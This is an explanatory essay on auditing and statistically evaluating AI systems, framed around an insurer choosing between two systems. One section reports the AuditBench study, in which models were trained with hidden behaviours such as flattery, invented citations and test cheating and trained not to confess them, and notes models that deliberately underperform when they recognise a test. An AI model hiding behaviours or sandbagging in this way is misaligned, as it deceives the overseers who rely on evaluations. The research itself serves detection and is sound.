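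The argument about misleading results is the hardest to settle. According to Casper and colleagues, a system can pass statistical tests for discrimination while its underlying reasoning remains biased, and a developer who knows the tests can adjust the outputs on those cases alone. O'Neil replies that an auditor need not care about the reasoning as long as the system *consistently* passes, preferably on a whole battery of tests. Her reply depends on which inputs "consistently" covers. Suppose a system recognises urgent messages mainly by the word "tonight". It might pass on a year of old emails and then fail when the insurer adds a web form that asks for the date of the operation. Its reasoning would not affect the outcomes until the inputs changed. O'Neil also doesn't answer the point about developers who know the tests, although secret test items would solve much of that problem.

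The two sides nearly agree about how unreliable explanations are. Casper and colleagues report that language models' justifications of their decisions tend not to match how the models reached those decisions, and O'Neil thinks explanations of algorithms are "almost always nonsense". O'Neil would measure harm instead of asking for explanations, while Casper and colleagues would use white-box methods to get better ones. An insurer can follow O'Neil's advice when it compares products, but may not be able to when it turns down a claim, because customers in some jurisdictions may have a right to an explanation of an automated decision that harmed them.

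Finally, Casper and colleagues complain that black-box audits give little help with repairing a fault. O'Neil accepts this too, and adds that an auditor whom a company pays for repairs has an incentive to find faults, or to find only the ones that can be repaired. That is a good reason to separate auditing from repair, but knowing the cause of a fault is just as useful to whoever repairs it.

O'Neil is therefore more convincing on outcomes in ordinary use, which are most of what a deployer needs to know about, and Casper and colleagues on causes and on behaviour too rare or too well hidden to appear in a log. They note that, without extra assumptions, no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a black box. This limit doesn't show that white-box methods find what behavioural tests miss, and in 2024 there was little systematic evidence on whether they do.

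### Do white-box methods find what behavioural tests miss?

The largest comparison so far supports only a modest role for white-box methods. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as agreeing with users even when they are wrong or inventing citations about AI safety. They trained half of the models on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour and half on documents that describe it. They then trained all of the models not to confess, using a weaker method for half of each group and a stronger one for the other half.

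An AI agent, running on the model Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of a run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another model judged whether any of them was right. The basic agent could only chat with its target and set its instructions. Other agents could also use one additional tool. The overall success rates for the basic agent and four of the others were:

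| Tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | Black-box | 35.5% |
| A helper model writes many texts for the target to continue | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The target writes what a user might say next, from many varied prompts | Black-box | 53.2% |
| A helper model supplies the openings of many replies | Black-box | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to make the target more honest | White-box | 22.3% |

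The white-box tools helped with the easiest targets, which were the models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession. The five tools had an average success rate of 46.9% on these models, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from conversations and had the weaker training. For models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success rate by 3 to 4 percentage points.

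These averages don't show that white-box tools helped with some behaviours and not others. One group of models is sceptical of AI regulation, but only when the conversation turns to specific legislation. In one version, the agent found this in 1 run out of 16 using chat alone. It found it in 8 runs with a white-box tool that breaks activations down into recognisable topics, because topics such as regulation and criticism of government kept coming up, and in 14 with a tool that describes activations in plain language. With two of the black-box tools, it found the behaviour in 15 runs. Another group of models gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaves normally with everyone else. No white-box tool helped with these models. But when the target had to write the user's side of the conversation, it wrote users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the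 behaviour in 15 and 14 runs out of 16 in the two versions with the weaker training.

So a black-box evaluator can sometimes find hidden and conditional behaviour, the kind that Casper and colleagues worried about, depending on what access "black-box" includes. The successful tools need control over the raw text that goes into the model, which many customers of a commercial chat service don't have. Those customers are closer to the agent that could only chat, which failed nearly two thirds of the time.

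These results may also underestimate white-box tools, because the agent sometimes failed to use relevant evidence that a tool had produced. With one model that cheats on impossible programming problems, the white-box tool picked out features about the format of competition problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about coding. A stronger agent, or a person, might have done better. On the other hand, planted behaviours may be easier to read from a network's internals than those that arise naturally. *AuditBench* mentions this possibility, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) also says it is unclear whether results with planted behaviours carry over to natural ones.

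Smaller exercises with human auditors have had mixed results. As Sheshadri and colleagues recount, three of four teams in a 2025 study by Marks and others found a model's hidden objective. In another 2025 study, by Taylor and others, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately performed below their ability. A model that holds back whenever it recognises a test produces the same results as an honest but weaker model.

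### What documents and internal data can add

Some questions, such as how much faster a company is improving its models now that AI does part of the research, can't be answered from a model's outputs or weights. An evaluator needs the company's records. The nonprofit evaluator METR got access to Anthropic's records for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

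Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's investigation. A team equivalent to two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although a figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised the team. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the growth rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the speed-up.

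Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, describing the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its main conclusions freely and say which findings rested on evidence it was not allowed to show. That is much better than silent editing, but readers still have to trust METR that the evidence supports its conclusions. Bot Mutiny notes that METR itself said the public had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Access also remained at Anthropic's discretion, and partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities.

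Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defends the general practice of showing evaluators information that could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, instead of publishing it, and having them publish reasoned conclusions. METR's independence makes this more credible than a company's own assurance. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it free use of their models (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, 2026).

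The access still had a clear benefit, because it revealed a difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report that no test of Claude would have exposed. In August, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version expressed less certainty and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR used numbers from that version to calculate a value of 1.97 for one of the main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of the time was low, but thought that the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

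Documents can also reveal that a conclusion has weak support. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that a staff survey it cited was little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of the survey's small sample and the way it framed its questions.

Casper and colleagues wrote in early 2024 that outside auditors of the leading systems had little more than black-box access. This has since changed at the top of the industry. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations would evaluate its models and safeguards from within the company. One of them, Apollo Research, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests on a finished model come too late for some risks, because a model can cause harm inside the company long before release. Apollo is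 sending six people for four months (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

The terms are narrower than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised (NPR, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's account of the conditions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Another of the four, Goodfire, will analyse the models' internals, mainly so that OpenAI's own researchers can make improvements. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and by O'Neil's definition it would be engineering rather than auditing.

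### What a typical deployer can see

An insurer will not get eleven weeks inside Anthropic, and what it can examine depends on how it obtains the model. If it rents a model over the internet, it can send inputs and read outputs, and some services may also let it see some word probabilities or fine-tune the model. If it downloads an open-weight model, it has white-box access in the newer sense, though often without the training data and usually without staff who know how to use the tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested. If it buys a finished product such as system A, it may not be able to see even the instructions and the harness.

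But the insurer is evaluating a whole system, and when it builds that system around a rented model, it can inspect everything except the model. It can read its own instructions, replay a conversation with one database entry changed, and test the filter that screens answers separately from the model that writes them. It can therefore answer many questions about what causes the system's behaviour without access to the model's weights.

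The insurer can even prove some things in the older sense, because the software around the model is ordinary code. Suppose only one function can send money to a customer, and it rejects any refund above €500 unless an employee has approved it. The insurer can read that function, confirm that there is no other route to the payment system, and so prove that no message will trigger an unapproved refund of €600, whatever the model writes. The proof covers only individual refunds above the limit. Two refunds of €300 would still get through unless the code also checks the customer's total.

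The model's answers need behavioural tests. The insurer can make those tests more useful by asking the seller for outside-the-box information, namely which failures it already knows about, what it tested, and whether any of the insurer's intended test items were in the training data. Above all, the insurer should ask for notice when the model changes. A new model can invalidate every success rate the insurer has measured, though the limit on refunds will still hold as long as nobody edits the code.

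## How precisely does a finite test set estimate expected performance?

So far, the insurer has known its systems' true success rates, which nobody does in practice. Suppose it draws 200 messages at random from last year's archive, runs both systems on them, and finds that A handles 93.3% well and B 89.45%. (Real scores on 200 messages would be multiples of 0.5%, but keeping the earlier figures makes comparison easier.) The insurer wants to know how far these scores could be from the success rates on all the messages it receives.

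Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, showed developers of language models how to estimate the precision of a test score. He treats the test items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The score estimates the mean over that population, which is what the evaluator wants to know. The statistics are old, but at the time most developers published scores without a margin of error. A later review, *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, still describes the use of such methods as uneven.

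### The standard error of a mean score

Suppose the n items are independent draws and the score on a single item has variance σ². Variances of independent quantities add, so the sum of the scores has variance nσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides the variance by n², which leaves σ²/n. The standard error is the square root of that:

$$SE = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n}}$$

If each score is 0 or 1 and the true success rate is θ, then σ² is θ(1 − θ). For system A, the standard error is √(0.933 × 0.067 / 200) = 0.0177, or about 1.8 percentage points. For B it is 2.2 points. A's 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of its score, from 89.8% to 96.8%. If many evaluators each drew their own 200 messages and calculated an interval this way, about 95% of their intervals would contain A's true rate.

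The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of messages, so the insurer needs four times as many to halve it. The calculation covers only the variation from random sampling. If the archive contains emails and customers now use a chat window, the messages come from the wrong population, and the standard error doesn't reflect the resulting error.

### Is it better to add items or to repeat them?

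A system can give different results on the same message, so the insurer could also run each message several times. Whether this helps depends on where the variance comes from. Let xᵢ be the mean score that the system would get on item i over endless runs. The variance of a single score then has two parts:

$$\sigma^2 = \mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]$$

The first part exists because some items are harder than others. The second is the randomness between runs of one item, averaged over the items. Running every item K times and averaging the results shrinks only the second part:

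$$SE^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(x_i) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]/K}{n}$$

If A always succeeds on 93.3% of messages and always fails on the rest, all the variance is between items, and repeating a message wastes money. If A instead has a 93.3% chance of success on every message, all the variance is within items, and five runs of 200 messages give as precise an estimate as one run of 1,000. The standard error after one run per message is 1.8 points in both cases, so the insurer needs at least two runs of each message to tell which case applies.

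If the two parts are equal for A, running each of the 200 messages five times reduces the standard error from 1.8 to 1.4 points, and no number of repeats would get it below 1.25. Spending the same 1,000 runs on 1,000 different messages would reduce it to 0.8. More generally, for a fixed total of T = nK runs, the squared standard error is (K·Var(xᵢ) + E[σᵢ²])/T, which never falls as K rises. Repeats make sense when runs are cheap and new items are expensive, for instance because a claims expert has to work out the right answer to each one. Even then, a few repeats give most of the benefit. In one of Miller's examples, where success rates on individual items are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, two runs per item remove a third of the variance, four remove half, and infinitely many would remove two thirds.

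*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much coding agents' scores vary between identical runs. The paper tested three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, running each configuration ten times on the 500 software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, which is large compared with the gains of two or three points that developers often announce.

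Their figures also show roughly how much repeated runs can reduce uncertainty. In the simpler harness, the model Devstral-2 averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 points between runs. If the 500 repairs are a random sample, the standard error of a single run is about 2.2 points, so only about a quarter of the variance comes from randomness between runs. For DeepSWE-preview in the other harness, the share is about half. Ten runs give only rough estimates of these shares, but in both cases a lot of uncertainty would remain after any number of repeats. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) reports a more extreme design, with 52 runs of each pairing on one task. This design can measure performance on that task very precisely, but it can't estimate how much performance varies between tasks.

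The insurer should test the model at the temperature it will use in deployment. *Temperature* controls how randomly the model picks each word, and Miller advises against lowering it to remove randomness from the results. At zero temperature, a model always gets right a true-or-false question that it previously got right 70% of the time, and always gets wrong one that it previously got right 30% of the time. This turns variance within items into variance between items, which repeated runs cannot reduce. The average score can also change, and in one of Miller's examples it rises from 67% to 75%. Bjarnason and colleagues found that agents' runs still diverged at zero temperature, and for one model and harness the standard deviation between runs rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points.

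### Accuracy on the test, or on work like it?

The standard error also depends on what the evaluator is trying to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is expected accuracy on the fixed items of a given test, from *generalised accuracy*, which is expected accuracy on the wider population of items that the test is meant to represent.

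For benchmark accuracy, the items are fixed, so the variance between items drops out and the squared standard error is E[σᵢ²]/(nK). For one run of Devstral-2 in the example above, the standard error is 1.1 points instead of 2.2. Using the simple formula σ/√n for benchmark accuracy gives needlessly wide intervals, and using the spread between runs for generalised accuracy gives intervals that are too narrow. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, says that the paper introducing Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, made the second mistake.

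The insurer wants generalised accuracy because its future messages will differ from last year's 200. Benchmark accuracy would suit a company whose test includes every task the model will do, such as filling in the same 40 standard forms.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalised accuracy with a *generalised linear mixed model* (GLMM). In a simple version, the probability P that system j succeeds on item i satisfies

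$$\log \frac{P_{ij}}{1 - P_{ij}} = a_j + b_i$$

where aⱼ represents the strength of the system and bᵢ how easy the item is. The left-hand side stretches probabilities onto a scale without upper or lower limits, so the two effects can simply add. The analyst assumes that the bᵢ follow a bell curve and estimates its width from the data. Since all the systems attempt the same items, their results jointly show which items are hard. Averaging P over the fitted bell curve then gives a system's generalised accuracy.

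Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 language models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning puzzles) and Global-MMLU Lite (general knowledge in several languages). According to NIST's *New Report*, the GLMM estimates of generalised accuracy were close to the plain averages but had narrower confidence intervals. On GPQA-Diamond, the simple formula gave the widest intervals, averaging several trials per item narrowed them, and the GLMM narrowed them further. Some pairs of models could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy.

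The method also separates the variance caused by differences in question difficulty from the variance in a model's repeated answers to the same question. The models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, "Penguins in a Table", which asks about small tables of data, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether an argument is valid. Question difficulty varied more in "Penguins in a Table", while answers to the same question varied more in "Formal Fallacies". Adding questions would therefore improve precision more for "Penguins in a Table", and repeating questions would improve it more for "Formal Fallacies".

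The narrower intervals require extra assumptions, some of which analysts can check against the data. An insurer comparing two systems would probably gain less, because it has much less information about each item's difficulty than NIST had with 22 systems.

### Items that come in groups

All of this assumes that the items are independent. But the insurer's 200 messages might come from 50 customers who wrote four each, and a system that misreads a customer's policy once will probably misread it again. Let ρ be the correlation between the scores of two items in the same group, and m the number of items per group. Each item now shares some of its luck with m − 1 others, so the variance of the sum grows from nσ² to nσ² + n(m − 1)ρσ². The standard error therefore grows by a factor of

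$$\sqrt{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With ρ = 0.3, A's standard error rises from 1.8 to 2.4 points, and the 200 messages give about as precise an estimate as 105 independent ones. With ρ = 1, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 50 independent messages.

Groups are rarely all the same size, so Miller recommends a more general formula for what statisticians call *clustered standard errors*. It takes every pair of items in the same group, multiplies their distances from the overall mean, and adds these products to the variance:

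$$SE_{clustered}^2 = SE^2 + \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_{c} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \neq i} (R_{i,c} - \bar{R})(R_{j,c} - \bar{R})$$

Here c labels the groups. If items in a group tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. Miller calculated both versions for Anthropic models on three tests:

| Test | Questions | Groups | Simple standard error | Clustered standard error |
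|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 |
| MGSM (school mathematics) | 2,500 | 250 problems, each in several languages | 0.86 | 1.62 |

Correcting for groups of related problems requires a fair number of groups. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 school mathematics problems from templates that each produce many variants of one question. A model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with 10 variants each. With 10 templates, simple 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time. Resampling whole templates, a common way to allow for groups, raised this only to 85%, because ten templates are too few to reliably estimate how much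 templates vary.

Qiu estimates ρ from earlier results on other sources and widens the simple interval by the factor above. For ordinary success rates, this brought the coverage of concentrated tests to between 93% and 98%. The size of the problem varies a lot. Among the maths templates, ρ was 0.74, measured with a single small model, while among the code repositories behind SWE-bench Verified it was 0.034 for a typical agent. An insurer that generates test messages by changing the names and dates in a few templates is probably closer to the maths templates.

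### Comparing two systems on the same items

The insurer wants to know whether A is better than B. If the systems had been tested on different messages, their squared standard errors would add, and the standard error of A's 3.85-point lead would be √(1.77² + 2.17²) = 2.8 points. But both systems answered the same messages, and a confusing message tends to lower both scores. The insurer can remove the effect of this shared difficulty by subtracting B's score from A's on each message and analysing the differences.

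Each difference is 1 if only A succeeds, −1 if only B succeeds, and 0 if both succeed or both fail. If the systems disagree on a share d of the messages and A's lead is δ, the differences have variance d − δ². If they disagree on 10% of messages, the variance is 0.10 − 0.0385² = 0.0985, and the standard error is √(0.0985/200), or 2.2 points. The 95% interval for A's lead narrows from [−1.6, 9.3] to [−0.5, 8.2] points.

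For scores of any kind, if r is the correlation between the two systems' scores across items,

$$SE_{A-B}^2 = SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B$$

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) reports correlations of 0.3 to 0.7 between leading models' question scores on popular tests. For the insurer's two systems, disagreement on 10% of messages corresponds to a correlation of about 0.38. This is near the low end of that range, so the assumed saving is fairly modest.

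The insurer can also gauge the uncertainty by counting the messages on which the systems disagree. There are about 20, and A wins roughly 14 of them. Twenty tosses of a fair coin would split at least that unevenly about 12% of the time, so the test doesn't establish which system has the higher average. If the insurer has to choose today, cares only about the average, and would pay the same for both, A is still the better choice.

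Pairing also makes it more useful to run each item several times. Wang separated the variance due to the choice of items from the variance due to randomness between runs, for more than 100,000 pairs of models on a range of tests with right and wrong answers. In paired comparisons, randomness between runs was typically the larger part, because the same items are hard for models of similar strength and pairing cancels most of that shared variation. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% have to differ by about 11 points for an unpaired comparison to detect the difference at the 5% level. Pairing reduces this to 8 points, and pairing with many runs per problem reduces it to between 2 and 4. Repeating items may therefore be worthwhile when comparing two similar systems, even if it isn't when measuring one.

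### How many items are enough?

A test can mislead the insurer by showing a lead that isn't real or by missing one that is. Evaluators usually limit the first risk to 5% by requiring the observed lead to exceed 1.96 standard errors. The chance of detecting a real lead of a given size is the test's *power*, and a common target is 80%. A true lead δ clears the threshold 80% of the time if it is 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Writing V for the variance of a single difference, the standard error is √(V/n), and solving for n gives

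$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \, V}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85\,V}{\delta^2}$$

For A's lead of 3.85 points, V is 0.0985, and the insurer needs about 520 paired messages to detect the lead. Without pairing, V is the sum of the two systems' variances, 0.157, and the insurer needs about 830 messages for each system. To detect a lead half as large, it would need roughly 2,100 paired messages, assuming the systems still disagree on 10% of them.

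With only 200 test items, the chance of detecting A's lead is about 41%. The observed lead must exceed 4.35 points to be significant, but the true lead is 3.85 points, so any significant lead for A will overstate the true one.

Miller's version of the formula shows the effect of repeats:

$$V = \omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}$$

Here ω² is the variance between items of the difference in the systems' expected scores, and the other terms are each system's randomness within items, divided by its number of runs. Miller concludes from an example that a new test needs about 1,000 questions to detect a 3-point difference. He calculates 969 using ω² = 1/9, but his stated assumptions imply 1/12, which reduces the number to about 727. His general advice still holds because the assumptions were only illustrative.

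Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that it takes about 9 runs of each agent to detect a 2-point improvement and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. These numbers apply to benchmark accuracy on the same 500 repairs, so even 36 runs might not establish that an agent is 1 point better at software repairs in general.

### Small test sets

A random draw of 200 messages contains only about ten urgent ones. If A handles six of them well, the formula used so far gives a 95% interval of 30% to 90%. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the mean of many independent scores approximately follows a bell curve, but ten scores are not many. If A had handled all ten well, the estimated variance would be zero and the interval would run from 100% to 100%, wrongly implying that there is no uncertainty.

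The *Wilson interval* avoids this by asking which true success rates θ are compatible with the observed rate, using the standard error that each candidate θ would imply:

$$|\hat{\theta} - \theta| \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Six successes in ten give an interval from about 31% to 83%, and ten in ten give 72% to 100%. If B handled nine of the ten urgent messages well, its interval would be 60% to 98%, which overlaps considerably with A's. The insurer's main reason to prefer B was its performance on urgent messages, which this test measures least precisely. The insurer can get a more precise estimate by including more urgent messages, but it would then have to calculate the average differently.

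Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, measured how often the usual 95% intervals contain the true success rate. They used simulated tests because the true rate is unknown for real systems. They drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 items), making 80,000 tests in total. The intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time with 100 items, and less often with fewer. Intervals from the *bootstrap*, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the observed scores, also contained the true rate less than 95% of the time.

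For a single system with independent items, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals. A simple Bayesian analysis treats all success rates as equally likely beforehand. After s successes in n items, θ follows a Beta(s + 1, n − s + 1) distribution. For six successes in ten items, the middle 95% of this distribution also runs from about 31% to 83%. For grouped items or paired comparisons, only Bayesian methods designed for those situations worked well on small samples in their tests.

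The simulations favoured the Bayesian methods somewhat, because the true rates came from the even distribution those methods assume. Bowyer and colleagues also tried other distributions, and the Bayesian intervals still generally did no worse than the usual ones. They avoid naming a test size at which the usual formula becomes safe. At 200 messages, the difference is already small. A's Wilson interval is 89.0% to 96.0%, and the usual formula gives 89.8% to 96.8%. The insurer can reasonably use Miller's formulas for the overall average and should use Wilson or Bayesian intervals for its urgent messages.

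### When a model does the scoring

If the insurer tests thousands of messages, it will probably have another language model decide whether each reply is acceptable. Such a grader makes mistakes, and testing more messages doesn't remove them. Its *sensitivity*, q₁, is the share of good replies that it passes, and its *specificity*, q₀, is the share of bad replies that it rejects. If a system's true success rate is θ, the expected share of replies that pass is

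$$\theta q_1 + (1 - \theta)(1 - q_0)$$

A grader that passes 95% of good replies and 20% of bad ones would score A at 90.0% and B at 87.1%. Both scores are too low, and A's lead shrinks from 3.85 points to 2.9. With a less accurate system, the same grader's score would be too high because it would have more bad replies to pass.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend solving the equation for θ:

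$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

where p̂ is the share of replies that passed. For A, this gives (0.900 + 0.80 − 1)/0.75, which recovers 93.3%. But the insurer has to estimate q₀ and q₁ from replies that people have graded too, and this adds uncertainty. If it has 100 good and 100 bad replies graded by people, A's standard error on 200 test messages is 3.9 points, by the formula that Lee and colleagues give. With unlimited test messages it would still be 2.7. If people simply graded A's replies to the 200 messages, the standard error would be 1.8. Lee and colleagues work out when automatic grading beats human grading alone, and a system that is nearly always right, with a grader this good, isn't such a case.

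*Prediction-powered inference* uses human grades more directly. It starts with the average human grade on a sample of the system's own replies, then adjusts that average by comparing the automatic grader's marks on the full test set with its marks on the sample. The analyst chooses the size of the adjustment to minimise the variance of the estimate. If the automatic grader is useless, the adjustment is close to zero and the estimate stays close to the human average. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) compared both kinds of correction with raw scores. When the grader was badly biased, none of the 90% intervals based on raw scores contained the true value, while the corrected intervals contained it about as often as they should.

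Comparisons are riskier, because a grader may have different error rates on the two systems. Suppose B writes so fluently that the grader passes half of its bad replies, compared with a fifth of A's. B now scores 90.3% and appears slightly better than A. If the insurer corrects both scores with the error rates it measured on A's replies, B gets 93.7% and A gets 93.3%, so the ranking is still wrong.

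*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports such a reversal in real data. It measures a grader's quality by J = q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. On biology questions, the grader Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates can then produce a confident conclusion in the wrong direction, because the correction divides by J, and a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. On mathematics questions, the grader's error rates were more similar for the two models, and the corrections worked better.

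Lee and colleagues note that their method remains valid when the test messages differ from those that people graded, whereas prediction-powered inference can then be biased. This holds only if the grader's error rates depend only on whether a reply is good. Fiedler's results show that this assumption can fail when the replies come from different models. The insurer can check the assumption by having people grade a random sample of replies from A and from B to the same test messages. It can then use prediction-powered inference for each system without assuming that the grader's error rates are the same for both.

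### When the supplier retrains the model

The estimates so far apply only to a system that stays the same. If the supplier of system A retrains its model on new data next spring, the insurer may hope that the same training method will again produce a good model. Luo and Barber (2024) proved in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance* that it is far harder to establish that a method produces good models than to establish that one model is good.

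The expected error of a particular trained model is different from the expected error of the training procedure, which is averaged over the training data it might receive. The model's expected error is easy to estimate with held-out data, meaning items that played no part in building the system. For example, 29 correct answers out of 29 held-out items are enough to conclude at the 5% level that a fixed model's error rate is below 10%.

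For the procedure, each independent observation requires a fresh training set and a newly trained model. Suppose that the procedure trains on n examples and that N examples are available in total. Luo and Barber consider tests that may run the procedure as often as they like, on any data they like, but make no assumptions about how it works. For a test at significance level α that tries to show that the procedure's error rate R is below a threshold τ, the power is at most approximately

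$$\alpha \left(1 + \frac{\tau - R}{1 - \tau}\right)^{N/n}$$

if the worst possible error rate is 100%. Take a procedure that always produces perfect models, and a test of whether it does better than a coin toss. With α = 5% and N barely larger than n, the power is at most about 10%. To show with 80% power that its error rate is below 10%, the evaluator would need at least 26 times as much data as a single training run uses.

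Clever reuse of the data doesn't overcome this limit. In some settings, a very simple test has close to the best possible power. It splits the data into separate batches, trains a model on each, and tries each model on one new item. A training procedure is *stable* if changing one training example makes little difference on average. Assuming stability doesn't help either, unless it is so strong that every training run produces practically the same performance.

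The theorem covers every procedure, including one that works well for years and then fails on a particular dataset. Real suppliers are more predictable. If a supplier's last five releases all did well on the insurer's messages, the sixth probably will too, but this prediction relies on a judgement about the supplier, and the test results alone can't guarantee it. Testing the new model directly takes much less work. The insurer can run it on a fresh random sample of messages, or on the old 200 if neither the supplier nor the insurer's staff have used them to adjust the system. Reusing the old messages also lets the insurer compare the two versions message by message.

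## Which cases should the test set contain?

A random sample of 200 messages contains too few urgent ones for the insurer to compare the two systems on them. The insurer can select messages in other ways and still get an unbiased estimate of average performance, provided it knows each message's probability of being selected. Hernández-Orallo distinguishes the definition of a benchmark (the problems M and their probabilities p) from the sample an evaluator draws from it. He argues that sampling in proportion to p is usually not the best way to estimate average performance.

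### Random draws and draws by task class

With the simple random draw used so far, the sample's plain mean score estimates the overall average, and the insurer doesn't need to know each message's class. But the number of urgent messages in the sample varies by chance, and anything from 4 to 16 would be unsurprising. If there are only 4, A's average will tend to be too high.

*Stratified sampling* removes this source of luck. The insurer fixes the number of items nₕ from each class h, takes the mean score in each class, and weights the means by the task mix:

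$$\hat{\Phi} = \sum_h p_h \bar{R}_h \qquad SE^2 = \sum_h \frac{p_h^2\,\sigma_h^2}{n_h}$$

Here σₕ² is the variance of scores within the class. If the insurer keeps to the task mix, with 160 routine questions, 30 billing disputes and 10 urgent messages, the standard error of A's average is 1.7 points, compared with 1.8 for a simple random draw. The gain is small because differences between the classes account for only a tenth of the variance in A's scores. For B, whose success rates are similar in all three classes, there is practically no gain. *Rank-Reliable Teacher-Guided Fitness Approximation for Expensive Evolutionary Optimization* (2026), a paper on designing very small neural networks, proves that stratifying in proportion to the mix is never less precise than a simple random draw of the same size, and that dividing the classes more finely never reduces the precision.

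Proportional stratification still leaves the insurer with ten urgent messages, on which A's success rate has a standard error of 15.5 points. The insurer can take more of them and let the weights correct the average. These are the standard errors for three ways of dividing 200 items, in percentage points:

| Routine / billing / urgent | A, average | A, urgent | B, average | B, urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
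| 160 / 30 / 10 | 1.7 | 15.5 | 2.2 | 11.3 |
| 120 / 40 / 40 | 1.6 | 7.7 | 2.3 | 5.6 |
| 67 / 67 / 66 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 3.0 | 4.4 |

With near-equal numbers of each message type, the standard error of A's average rises by 0.3 points, while that of its urgent score falls by 9.5. This matters when choosing between the systems. Even without pairing their results, the 25-point gap between them on urgent messages is more than three standard errors with 66 urgent messages, but only 1.3 with ten.

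The middle row is probably the best choice. Quadrupling the urgent messages makes A's average slightly more precise, because A's results on urgent messages vary so much that ten were too few even for estimating the average. *Neyman allocation*, the division that gives the most precise average, makes nₕ proportional to pₕσₕ, which for A is about 138, 40 and 22. Equal numbers reduce the precision of B's average more than A's, because most of B's uncertainty comes from routine questions.

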